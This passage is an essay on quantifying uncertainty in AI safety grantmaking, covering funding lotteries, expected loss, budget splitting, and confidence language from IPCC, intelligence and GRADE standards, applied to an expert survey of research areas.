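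Broad tiers can therefore be reliable even when neighbouring ranks are not. Again assuming a rating variance of 1, the chance that the area in 10th place, managing conflicts between different values, is better than another area is 54% for the one in 11th place, 84% for the one in 38th and 99% for the one in 67th. A funder could reasonably treat the first 15 areas as one group and the last 15 as another, with no order inside either group. It helps to leave the areas in between as an unplaced middle group, because if two tiers met, the areas on either side of the boundary would be as hard to tell apart as any other neighbours.

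### Drawing lots near the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main research funder, has used a middle group of this kind for its junior fellowships and chosen at random among the applications in it. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for the SNSF, propose a statistical rule for deciding which applications enter the draw.

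Their model treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the proposal's true quality, the strictness of the assessor and random error. From this they calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each of the other proposals is better. For example, under the simple pairwise probabilities from before, latent capabilities has a 25% chance of being better than oversight, and the validation of interpretability methods has a 14% chance. Among these three, the expected rank of oversight is therefore 1 + 0.25 + 0.14 = 1.4, and the other two have expected ranks of 2.0 and 2.6. Ordinary ranks of 1, 2 and 3 would make them look further apart than they are.

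The funder then draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. If a proposal's 50% interval overlaps the line, it can go into a lottery. Heyard and colleagues applied the rule to five panels from the fellowship round of February 2020. Three panels needed no lottery because they had a clear gap at the line. Under the rule, five proposals in medicine qualified for funding outright and four entered a lottery for the last two places. In science and engineering, four qualified outright and four entered a lottery for the last two places.

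Wider intervals would have put more proposals into the lottery. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% level "a political choice", made to keep the lottery groups small because lotteries are controversial. In their simulations of panels with ten assessors and 50 proposals, the ranking method was modestly more accurate than ranking by simple averages, with a typical error in a proposal's rank of about 1.9 places instead of 2.1.

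There is good evidence that funding cutoffs are partly arbitrary. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study that took 2,705 grant applications and repeatedly simulated drawing a different set of reviewers. Of the 620 applications that won money, 59% would sometimes have lost. Only 9% of all the applications won in every simulation.

One objection to lotteries is that they throw away information. If one project has a 52% chance of being better than another and costs the same, a funder gains a little on average by choosing it. Wang tested this with 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing those with the highest average scores would have beaten a lottery by 6.6 percentile points in later citations. But that lottery included every rejected paper,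 whereas Heyard and colleagues would draw only from proposals near the funding line, where scores are much less informative. The test also left out the 30% of papers whose citations Wang could not trace.

A second objection is that a lottery can't help a proposal that scores too low to enter it. If all the assessors share a prejudice against an unusual idea, its score will be far below the line. Heyard and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical method can make up for poor assessments.

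Many applicants seem willing to accept random selection. When New Zealand's Health Research Council asked applicants to one of its schemes, about two in three favoured it. According to Wang, surveyed scientists reject purely random funding but accept a lottery among the proposals left after reviewers have removed the weaker ones.

The best arguments for a lottery are that it avoids long discussions about nearly equal proposals and leaves less room for favouritism. It also has a benefit for AI safety that these authors don't discuss. If a funder chooses by lot between projects it can't tell apart, it can later compare the winners with the losers to see what the money achieved. A few lotteries with four entrants each would provide too little data to learn much, but several funders could pool their results.

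### What a wrong choice would cost

A funder deciding whether to investigate further needs to know the expected loss from a choice as well as the chance that the choice is wrong. The expected loss is the average amount of good the funder gives up by not choosing the best option, counting zero when the choice is right.

Suppose a funder can support project A or project B for the same price. A would certainly reduce risk by 10 units. B has a 30% chance of reducing it by 25 units and a 70% chance of reducing it by 2, for an average of 8.9. A is better on average and has a 70% chance of turning out better. But there is a 30% chance that choosing A means giving up 15 units, so the expected loss from choosing A is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 units, almost half of the reduction A provides.

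The expected loss is also the most that any further research could be worth. A perfect study would raise the average result from 10 units to 14.5, because the funder would choose B whenever it was going to succeed. A more realistic study might be right 80% of the time, whether B is good or bad. It would then favour B in 38% of cases, made up of 24% where B really is good and 14% where it isn't. A funder who follows the study's advice gets an average of

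0.24 × 25 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.62 × 10 = 12.5 units

If impact is proportional to spending, the study is worth buying as long as it costs less than about 20% of the budget, because 80% of 12.5 is 10. The study must also be quick enough that the delay doesn't reduce impact by more than the study increases it.

Now suppose that B's good outcome is 9 units instead of 25. B is then worse than A whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing to this funder, even though B's value is still uncertain. Research is only worth paying for if it could change the decision. Choosing between latent capabilities and feature analysis is close to this situation. The expected loss from preferring latent capabilities is about 0.005 points of promise score, compared with 0.25 points for preferring oversight to latent capabilities. The loss is 0.65 points for the near tie between 13th and 14th place. (Allowing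 for shared error would raise all three.)

Better evaluation can help a lot when there are many options and the estimates are poor. In titotal's model, the highest of 30 estimates is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying that by w gives the chosen programme's true effect. The programme saves 182 lives per $1 million when the errors have a standard deviation of 50, and 91 when it is 200. A funder who could reduce the standard deviation from 200 to 50 could spend up to half its budget doing so and still save as many lives. Real funders don't know how much a study will reduce their errors, so this example illustrates the scale of the benefit and is not a rule for setting budgets.

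Thirteen more raters would bring the survey's top area up to sixteen ratings on importance and at least sixteen on tractability, and would reduce its standard error from about 3.5 to 1.6 if ratings have a variance of 1. At ten minutes each, they would need just over two hours in total, which is little time to spend before investing $10 million. But at the survey's response rate, recruiting them would take about 130 invitations, and the field may not have that many suitable people. Extra raters also would not reduce errors that all raters share. If the main doubt is whether forecasting new capabilities would also speed up dangerous ones, the money would be better spent on studying that question directly.

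### Splitting the money

A funder who can't tell which of two projects is better can support both. Whether this is wise depends on how quickly each project runs out of good uses for money. If every dollar does as much good as the last, splitting the money lowers the expected benefit, because some of it goes to the project that looks worse. If each extra dollar does less good than the last, splitting can be much better than choosing one.

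Suppose the benefit of each of two projects, A and B, is proportional to the square root of its funding, and A does 10% more good than B with any given amount. The best division is 55% for A and 45% for B. An even split achieves 99.9% as much, while giving everything to A achieves 74%. A funder choosing between them has little reason to pay for a study of which is better. The case for splitting is weaker if a project needs a minimum sum to do anything useful.

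Spreading money across the top few areas reduces the optimizer's curse but does not remove it. The survey's top five areas have an average published score of 20.1 and an average corrected score of 16.8, so they are overrated by 3.3 points on average, compared with 4.4 for the top area alone.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, divides its grants using a simulation instead of averaging its experts' opinions. Each expert, called a recommender, first states how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation. In the simulation, recommenders then take turns directing money to wherever they think the next amount would do the most good, given what each organisation has already received. This favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody mildly likes.

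For example, suppose two recommenders value three organisations, and there is enough money for two grants:

| | Organisation X | Organisation Y | Organisation Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recommender | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Second recommender | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 |

If the grants go by average score, Y comes first and X and Z tie for the other grant. If the recommenders take turns, X and Z get the money and Y gets none. Taking turns works better if each recommender knows something about their favourite that the other doesn't, but worse if each has overestimated their favourite.

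Recommenders have good reason to be unsure which it is. Zvi, who has been a recommender three times, writes that he spent well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications. In his own guide he therefore groups organisations by cause and gives each one of three confidence levels instead of ranking them. "High" means he knows enough to be confident that an organisation is at least a good choice. "Low" is still a recommendation, but one donors should check for themselves. He lowers his confidence somewhat in organisations he last looked at in 2024, because his information is out of date.

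Wang's study was meant to test "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Papers with one unusually high score did no better than a lottery once Wang had adjusted for the average score. Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 citation percentiles higher than those chosen for a lone supporter. This is some evidence against relying on lone supporters, but it is weaker than it seems. Wang inferred support from scores, and reviewers might choose more carefully if each had only one ticket. The study also measured average citations, so it can't show whether lone supporters find more of the rare great successes, which is the main reason for giving them a say.

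A funder can settle this after collecting ratings if it records each expert's valuations separately. It can then average them or let the experts take turns, but it can't recover the separate valuations from an average.

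## How to state confidence in a recommendation

When a funder tells a board, a donor or the public that one area is probably better than another, they need to know how likely the advice is to be right and how good the evidence is. Writers often combine these in a phrase such as "we are fairly confident", which could mean a 65% chance of being right based on excellent data or a 90% chance based on a hunch.

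### Probability and the quality of evidence

Suppose a grantmaker thinks there is a 60% chance that project A will do more good than project B. She may have reached that figure after studying both teams' past work and talking to ten independent experts, or after a five-minute chat with a friend. If she has to choose today, she should choose A either way. But if she can wait a month, the difference matters, because further research would probably change her estimate much more if it was based only on the chat. If a recommendation states the quality of the evidence along with the probability, readers can judge how much the probability might change with further research.

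Michael Dickens gave a good example when he explained his donations in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 he was unsure whether disruptive protests help slow dangerous AI, and he hadn't looked into it. A year later he had read some of the research, found it mixed, and was still unsure. His probability had hardly changed, but anyone thinking of paying for a literature review would want to know whether he was unsure because he hadn't read the research or because the research was mixed.

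Some combinations of probability and evidence don't make sense. People who give a probability should expect new evidence to leave it unchanged on average, since otherwise they should change it now. Someone at 97% can therefore have at most a 7.5% chance of ending up at 60% or lower, because a larger chance would pull the average below 97%. Someone at 60% could have as much as a 50% chance of ending up at 20% or lower. An extreme probability implies that a person already knows a lot, so weak evidence usually goes with a probability nearer the middle.

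### Climate reports, intelligence reports and medical guidelines

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likelihood" as the probability of an outcome. "Confidence" is a judgement about whether a finding is valid, rated in five steps from very low to very high. It depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the level of agreement (low, medium or high). IPCC authors must also write a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to the finding.

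IPCC authors should normally state a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they should state their confidence in the direction and explain why they don't expect the opposite. If they know less than that, they should describe only the evidence and the agreement. They must not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

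The weak point of this system, at least for AI safety, is that experts can agree because they share an error, and their agreement then raises the stated confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion.

American intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Its analysts use many of the same words as climate scientists, with different meanings:

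| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC) or almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC) or roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) or almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

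The chance that oversight of LLM agents is a better area than detecting latent capabilities came out earlier as 75%, 61% or 59%, depending on the method. An intelligence analyst would call all three "likely", but a climate scientist would call only 75% "likely" and the other two "about as likely as not". A funder who uses these words should therefore print the numbers next to them.

ODNI also tells analysts to name indicators that would change a judgement, and to explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks the rules. They should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. The IPCC, by contrast, tells its authors that they should usually not give a probability when the evidence is poor.

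Confidence levels have not worked well in intelligence reports, according to a 2019 critique by the National Intelligence University that the government released five years later (NIU, 2024). The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. Every agency stressed the quality of its sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers were confused. In NIU's example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgement is low. NIU calls this nonsensical, which fits the arithmetic above, since a probability of 97% leaves little room for a change of mind.

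A funder can avoid much of this confusion by giving the reasons for its level of confidence instead of a label. "Only three people rated this area, and all of them chose to rate it" is more informative than "low confidence" and can't be mistaken for a probability.

Many clinical guidelines also rate the strength of the recommendation itself, using a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) explain in *Going from evidence to recommendations* that this strength reflects how confident one can be that a treatment's desirable effects outweigh its undesirable ones. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, all or almost all people would choose a strongly recommended treatment. If informed people might reasonably choose differently, the recommendation is weak, or "conditional", an alternative term mentioned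 in *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future*. The American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones.

GRADE has a separate scale for certainty in the evidence. Ratings start at high or moderate for randomised trials and at low or very low for observational studies, and there are five standard reasons to lower them. GRADE is for measured treatment effects, not opinions about research, but the five reasons are a useful checklist for the survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

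| Reason to lower certainty | How far it applies to the survey |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Respondents chose which fields to rate, and most chose their own |
| Imprecision | Many averages come from three or four people |
| Inconsistency | Raters disagreed sharply about some areas, such as verifiable AI architectures |
| Indirectness | The statements are about solving a problem and making progress on it, not about risk reduced per dollar |
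| Publication bias | This matters little, because the team published the average for every area with enough ratings and listed the areas it dropped |

On this checklist, the survey is weak evidence about where a grant would reduce risk the most, but a recommendation based on it can still be strong. *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* (2016) lists four main factors behind a recommendation: the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, people's values, and resources. Asking a dozen more experts before spending $10 million costs little and could prevent an expensive mistake, so a funder can recommend it strongly even though nobody knows which area is best.

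A recommendation can also depend on donors' values even when the evidence is strong. Suppose excellent evidence showed that one project would prevent many accidents that kill hundreds of people, and that another would slightly lower the chance of human extinction. Donors would still disagree about which to fund, so the recommendation would have to be conditional on what they value. The survey has a similar limitation. Its importance statement counts any harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion, so the ratings don't directly measure what a donor who cares only about extinction wants to know.

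### What readers take from words and numbers

Sherman Kent, one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, was an early advocate of assigning numbers to words that express probability. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, he imagines an analyst who has seen an enemy airfield and must guess whether the runway will be extended. If the analyst calls this "possible", readers learn only that it is neither certain nor impossible, whereas "probably" makes a stronger claim and tells them more.

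Kent had learned this from experience. In 1951 he and his colleagues agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When he later asked what odds each of them had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Later experiments confirm that readers vary in a similar way. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, understood sentences from IPCC reports. Participants gave the probability they thought each sentence expressed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. When the sentence also gave the numerical range, participants' answers were closer to the definitions, and they distinguished better between the terms. The pattern was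 much the same across languages.

Numbers may be enough to state confidence, without words such as "likely". In 2021, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared words alone, numbers alone and both together in an experiment with about 1,200 people. Participants understood numbers much better than words, and adding words to the numbers did not improve their understanding further.

Numbers also leave less room for interpretation than words when the subject is catastrophe. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret likelihood words differently depending on the size of the consequences. A reader might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a different probability for the end of civilisation than for the late delivery of a software tool. They also recommend stating the probabilities of both outcomes, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. A funder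 who reports a 60% chance that oversight is the better area can add that there is a 40% chance that latent capabilities is better.

Admitting uncertainty may lose advisers less of their readers' trust than some of them fear. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues showed 5,780 people, including some on the BBC News website, facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some participants saw a single figure, some a numerical range, and some a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

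These results support giving a range, but they come from members of the public reading about measured quantities. Nobody seems to have run the same test on donors reading advice about AI safety, where an honest range can extend from nearly useless to extremely valuable. A donor might well lose interest in an adviser who reports such a wide range, even though it is accurate, but a donor persuaded by false confidence may feel misled later.

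### "Directional" results and "strong expert consensus"

In the caveat to their summary, O'Brien and colleagues write that the small sample and uneven coverage limit statistical confidence, and they ask readers to treat the results as "directional". Elsewhere they call the survey one piece of evidence among many. That is fair, although "directional" is vague when it describes a ranking. The ratings support the claim that areas near the top are better than areas near the bottom, but "directional" could also mean that each area is better than the next one down, which the ratings can't show.

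The table of advice for funders, just above that caveat, is much bolder. For grants of under $10 million over the next two years, the team recommends evaluations of dangerous capabilities, "scalable oversight tools" and test environments for groups of AI agents. It justifies all three with "High promise, strong expert consensus, undercapitalized relative to risk". The survey's numbers for the closest research areas are these:

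| Recommendation | Closest research areas | Rank | Raters | Published variance (importance / tractability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | CBRN, deception and cyber evaluations | 2nd, 3rd and 5th | 3 to 4 | None |
| | Detecting latent capabilities | 6th | 16 | 0.38 / 0.20 |
| Scalable oversight tools | Five areas in the category "scalable oversight and alignment techniques" | 32nd to 69th | 8 to 10 | None |
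| Multi-agent test environments | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7th | 7 | None |
| | Multi-agent security | 8th | 6 to 7 | 0.29 / 0.40 |

"Strong expert consensus" reasonably describes the ratings for detecting latent capabilities, but it fits the ratings for CBRN evaluations much less well. Only three people rated the importance of CBRN evaluations. They agreed closely (an average of 4.67 means they answered 5, 5 and 4), but three people are too few to show a consensus in the field.

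The biggest mismatch is in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check directly. Its five areas have an average promise score of 11.8, compared with 13.7 for all ranked areas. One of them, iterated distillation and amplification, is also on the team's list of important areas with relatively low tractability. Perhaps "scalable oversight tools" refers to the oversight and monitoring of LLM agents, which ranked fourth and had nine raters who mostly agreed. If so, the advice is sound but mislabeled, and a funder who looked up the category by name would support work that respondents rated below average.

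The claim that these areas have too little money has the least support, because the survey had no question about how much funding each area already had. O'Brien and colleagues report that five of the 31 respondents who prioritised the top evaluation and monitoring approaches named a lack of funding for talented people as the main bottleneck. The others didn't mention this, though they may have agreed.

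Some smaller statements about agreement are also wrong, some too strong and others too weak. The team writes that evaluation methodology has the second-lowest variance of any area, but it has the fourth-lowest. The table lists the five lowest variances from highest to lowest, so someone probably mistook the row number for the rank. The team also writes that four of the five lowest-variance areas are in the top 15, but all five are.

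A more accurate rationale would have been about as short: "Sixteen researchers rated work on detecting hidden capabilities, and nearly all thought it important and ready for funding. Three or four people rated each of the other evaluation areas." Funders could then see which part of the advice is based on more ratings.

### Percentages for single claims, or labels for organisations

Independent advisers to AI safety donors disagree about how many numbers to publish. Dickens attaches a percentage to many individual claims. In 2024, for example, he estimated a 98% chance that natural risks are less concerning than human-caused ones, an 80% chance that policy work is more promising than technical research, and a 55% chance that the world would be better off without one of the organisations he reviewed. Readers can see which claims he considers almost certain and which barely more likely than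 not, and they can reject one without rejecting the rest.

He then reviewed 28 organisations, ranked five finalists, and sorted the rest into tiers, such as those he would fund with more money and those he would not fund. His comments on the evidence are as useful as his percentages. He spent only one or two hours on each organisation, warned that he could be substantially wrong in many cases, and was nearly indifferent between his third and fourth choices. He also disclosed that he knew people at his fourth choice and had tried to correct for it.

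In one writer's only numerical model, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as technical research, or more than 1,000 times with somewhat more pessimistic inputs. He told readers that he had chosen policy before building the model and would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that choice. The model therefore explains his opinion but adds almost no evidence for it. Readers could not have worked this out from the numbers alone.

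Probabilities for single claims don't add up to a probability for the recommendation. Dickens gave 80% to policy over technical research, 80% to working against AI companies instead of with them, and 85% to slowing AI down instead of advancing safety and capabilities together. If a recommendation needed all three to be true, and they were independent, its chance of being right would be

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.54, or 54%.

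If the three tended to be true or false together, the chance could be as high as 80%. His advice may not depend on all three, but he didn't state how likely his first choice was to be the best. A donor who followed the list would want to know that most.

Zvi groups organisations by cause and labels them instead of ranking them. He tells donors to use their own theory of impact and not to let him or anyone else decide for them what is important or which strategies work, especially in AI policy, where a campaign that one donor considers valuable can seem harmful to another. He also thinks the best opportunities are often ones a donor knows about personally, and that relying on their own knowledge keeps donors from all making the same mistakes, as they would if they followed the same list.

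His labels are ambiguous because "high confidence" covers both how good he thinks an organisation is and how much he knows about it. He might give a "low" because he looked closely and had doubts, or because he had no time to look, and he says the reason is often purely a lack of time. His comments on each organisation help to separate these cases, but a donor who filters his website by confidence will not see the difference.

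Readers also can't learn anything from an organisation's absence. It may be missing because Zvi considers it a poor use of additional money, because he thinks his full opinion would not help it, because it asked to be removed, or because he hadn't heard of it. Leaving organisations out silently is considerate in a small field where people know one another, but it hides the negative judgements that would save donors the most money.

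In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published advice on what he called "reasoning transparency". He asks writers to open with a summary of their main conclusions, indicate which considerations matter most to them, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. A writer can follow this advice without giving a number for every claim. For example, "I skimmed two papers on this" describes the support adequately and makes its weakness clearer than a number would.

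The main argument for publishing numbers, made by Kent, is that vague words let people who disagree believe that they agree. Numbers also let others check a forecast later and work out what would follow if one input changed. The main argument for withholding rankings is that donors will read too much into them. For example, a promise score of 21.25 looks like a measurement, but its second decimal place is meaningless when there were only three or four raters.

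That is a good reason to avoid ranks and decimal places, but a weak reason to avoid probabilities. "There is a 55% chance that A is better than B" shows readers that the adviser can hardly separate the two, which neither a rank nor a label conveys. Even if the adviser withholds the order, a donor with $10,000 and a list of organisations marked "high" still has to choose, and will look for hints of a preference. Zvi himself names an overall favourite, Lightcone Infrastructure, and discloses his ties to it.

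His point about differing values is harder to answer, because no single probability suits donors who want different things. An adviser can partly address it with conditional advice, such as one recommendation for donors who expect AGI by 2032 and another for those who expect it later. The Summit vote on misaligned AI also split by when voters expected AGI. Where donors disagree about whether a policy would be good or bad, an adviser can report how likely a campaign is to succeed and let them judge the policy themselves.

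### Rewriting an overconfident recommendation

A hurried reader of the survey's ranking might advise funders as follows:

> Experts rank capability forecasting as the most promising area of AI safety research. Funders should support it first.

The survey calls capability forecasting "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns". O'Brien and colleagues don't give this advice, but it seems to follow from their list. Almost every word of the advice needs more information.

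The phrase "most promising" leaves unclear what is being estimated. In the survey, it means the highest promise score, which doesn't measure how much a particular grant would lower the risk.

The time horizon is also missing. The tractability ratings cover two years that have nearly run out, and the importance ratings have no date.

The recommendation should replace "experts" with the number of raters, which was three for importance and four for tractability, and should say that they all chose to rate this category. By comparison, sixteen people rated the detection of latent capabilities.

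A claim that an area ranks first should come with a probability. If individual ratings have a variance of 1, the uncorrected scores imply a 76% chance that forecasting is a better area than detection. But scores based on few raters need a larger correction towards the average, as explained earlier, and this correction puts detection ahead unless ratings vary little. The table shows the corrected probabilities for three assumed variances. "Above average" means better than the average of the 76 ranked areas.

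| Assumed variance of ratings | Forecasting is better than detection | Forecasting is above average | Detection is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 91% | over 99% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 80% | 98% |

This changes the advice as well as the wording. The survey gives no good reason to fund forecasting before detection, but it does suggest that both are better than average. All these figures would be closer to 50% if they accounted for errors that raters of the same area share.

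The evidence is weak for the reasons in the GRADE checklist, and nobody has compared the ratings with results. The advice should also mention one respondent's worry that forecasting could speed up dangerous capabilities.

The last thing to add to the recommendation is what would reverse it. Suppose the funder asks thirteen more specialists to rate forecasting. If they rate it as highly as the first few did, the chance that forecasting is better than detection rises to about 84%, assuming a variance of 1. If their ratings average only 3.5 for importance and 3.4 for tractability, forecasting's score falls to 13.6, roughly the average for all ranked areas. The advice could also change for reasons unrelated to the survey. For example, another funder might cover the best forecasting projects, or the only available team might be weak.

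How much of this to include depends on the reader. Zvi advises people who give a large amount, by their own standards, to do research in proportion. He advises small donors to do only as much checking as is worth their time, since a demand for thorough research might stop them from giving at all. A small donor could receive this version:

> We suggest capability forecasting as one of several good options for a donation to AI safety research. In a survey from early 2025, the few researchers who rated it were enthusiastic, and it is probably better than the average area. But there is only about a 40% chance that it is better than work on detecting AI models' hidden abilities, which more people rated. The evidence is weak, because people mostly rated their own fields and nobody has checked the ratings against results. If you already know of a strong project in another area, our suggestion is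 not a reason to switch.

A grantmaker with $10 million to spend needs the assumptions and the conditions as well:

> We suggest inviting proposals on both capability forecasting and the detection of latent capabilities, and choosing between them by the quality of the projects. This advice suits funders who want to prevent any AI accident or attack that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion, but it may not suit those who care only about extinction. It is based on a survey of technical researchers who answered between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated how much solving each area's problems would reduce the risk, with no deadline, and whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress, but not the effect of one more grant. Three people rated the importance of forecasting and four rated its tractability, while sixteen rated detection on both. We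 put the chance that forecasting is the better area at 30% to 56%, depending on how much ratings vary from person to person. The chance of being better than the survey's average area is 80% to 99% for forecasting and at least 98% for detection. These figures assume that raters of the same area did not share a mistake. If they did, all the figures should be closer to 50%. The evidence is weak. The raters chose their own fields, their answers are old for a fast-moving subject, and one respondent feared that forecasting could speed up dangerous capabilities. We recommend asking about a dozen more specialists, including some from outside the field, before you commit the full amount. We would put forecasting first if they were as enthusiastic as the original raters. We would drop it if they rated it no better than average, if a closer study showed that it mainly helps to build more dangerous systems,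 or if you expect the danger to arrive before the research could help. If another funder has already paid for the best projects in either area, we would support the other.
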